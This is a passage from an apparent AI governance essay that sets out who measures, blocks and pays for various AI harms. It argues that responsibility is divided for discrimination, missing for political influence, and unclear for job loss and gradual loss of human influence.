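| Psychological harm | Developers, with no agreed measure | Developers; the EU and some data or consumer regulators in particular cases | The developer, for a recognised illness under the EU's new rules; elsewhere, courts decide |
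| Discrimination | Employers and lenders; also suppliers in the EU from December 2027 | Courts and equality regulators, for a particular use | The employer or lender, and sometimes the supplier |
| Influence on politics | Developers, with methods still in development | Developers; the EU | Empty, although the EU can fine a developer |
| Job loss | Statistical agencies and researchers | Empty | Workers, employers through redundancy pay, and taxpayers |
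| Gradual loss of human influence | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Responsibility is less clear when a harm is hard to connect to one victim and one decision, even if the harm is severe. Gradual loss of human influence could be the worst outcome in the table, yet responsibility for it is less clear than for a single biased rejection, which is among the mildest. An equality tribunal needs an applicant and an employer, and a product liability court needs an injured person and a defect, so neither can act on a slow change in who holds power.

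### Divided responsibility or none

A gap in such a table is not necessarily a failure, because different parties can be responsible for different harms. With cars, the manufacturer is responsible for the brakes, the driver for the speed, and the highway authority for a badly designed junction. McDermid and colleagues propose a comparable division for AI. Sector regulators would deal with models in ships, hospitals and cars, while national AI regulators would handle direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence elections. The national regulators would also look for failures that cross sectors, such as a fault that brought down the booking systems for trains, planes and ferries at once.

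Dividing responsibility among several bodies assigns each harm to people who understand it. An equality regulator knows far more about unfair hiring than a team that studies nerve agents does. The division also limits the power of any single body. A body responsible for every harm from AI would have to decide which jobs deserve protection and which political arguments count as manipulation, and few people would want OpenAI or a safety inspector to make those choices.

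But dividing responsibility works only if the responsible parties together cover every harm, and they often don't cover political influence. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework partly because it thought the problem needed solutions from society. Most election authorities regulate parties and campaigns, not the models they use. Courts usually require claimants to show a loss of their own, which is hard for a voter who read a persuasive lie. Each of these positions is reasonable, but outside the EU they leave no one responsible for a model's effect on an election. The scheme McDermid and colleagues describe would close this gap, but it depends on national AI regulators with real powers, and Britain and the United States have testing institutes instead.

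The case for dividing responsibility is therefore strong for discrimination and, in Europe, increasingly strong for psychological harm. It is weak for misalignment below the catastrophic level, but this is simple to fix. The developer already has the expertise and the power to stop a release. It would take proper responsibility for these harms if it named the person who accepts the remaining risk and published the test result at which that person must refuse the release. A law could require both without deciding whether a misaligned goal is a malfunction.

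Job loss differs from the other omitted harms because it may be right that no one can block a model over it. A government that could block a model for doing people's work too well would have to judge which productivity improvements to allow. Most countries have instead let employers adopt new machines and have spread some of the cost through taxes, benefits and retraining. On that view, elected governments are responsible for dealing with the harm, and the serious question is whether they are preparing for its scale.

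Governments are again the obvious choice to take responsibility for a gradual loss of human influence, but this answer works less well here. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments would have less and less reason to listen to their citizens. The harm could therefore weaken the institution responsible for addressing it, whereas corrosion in a gas tank does not make its inspector less interested in finding it. A government that means to take responsibility would have to act early, while the evidence is still poor.
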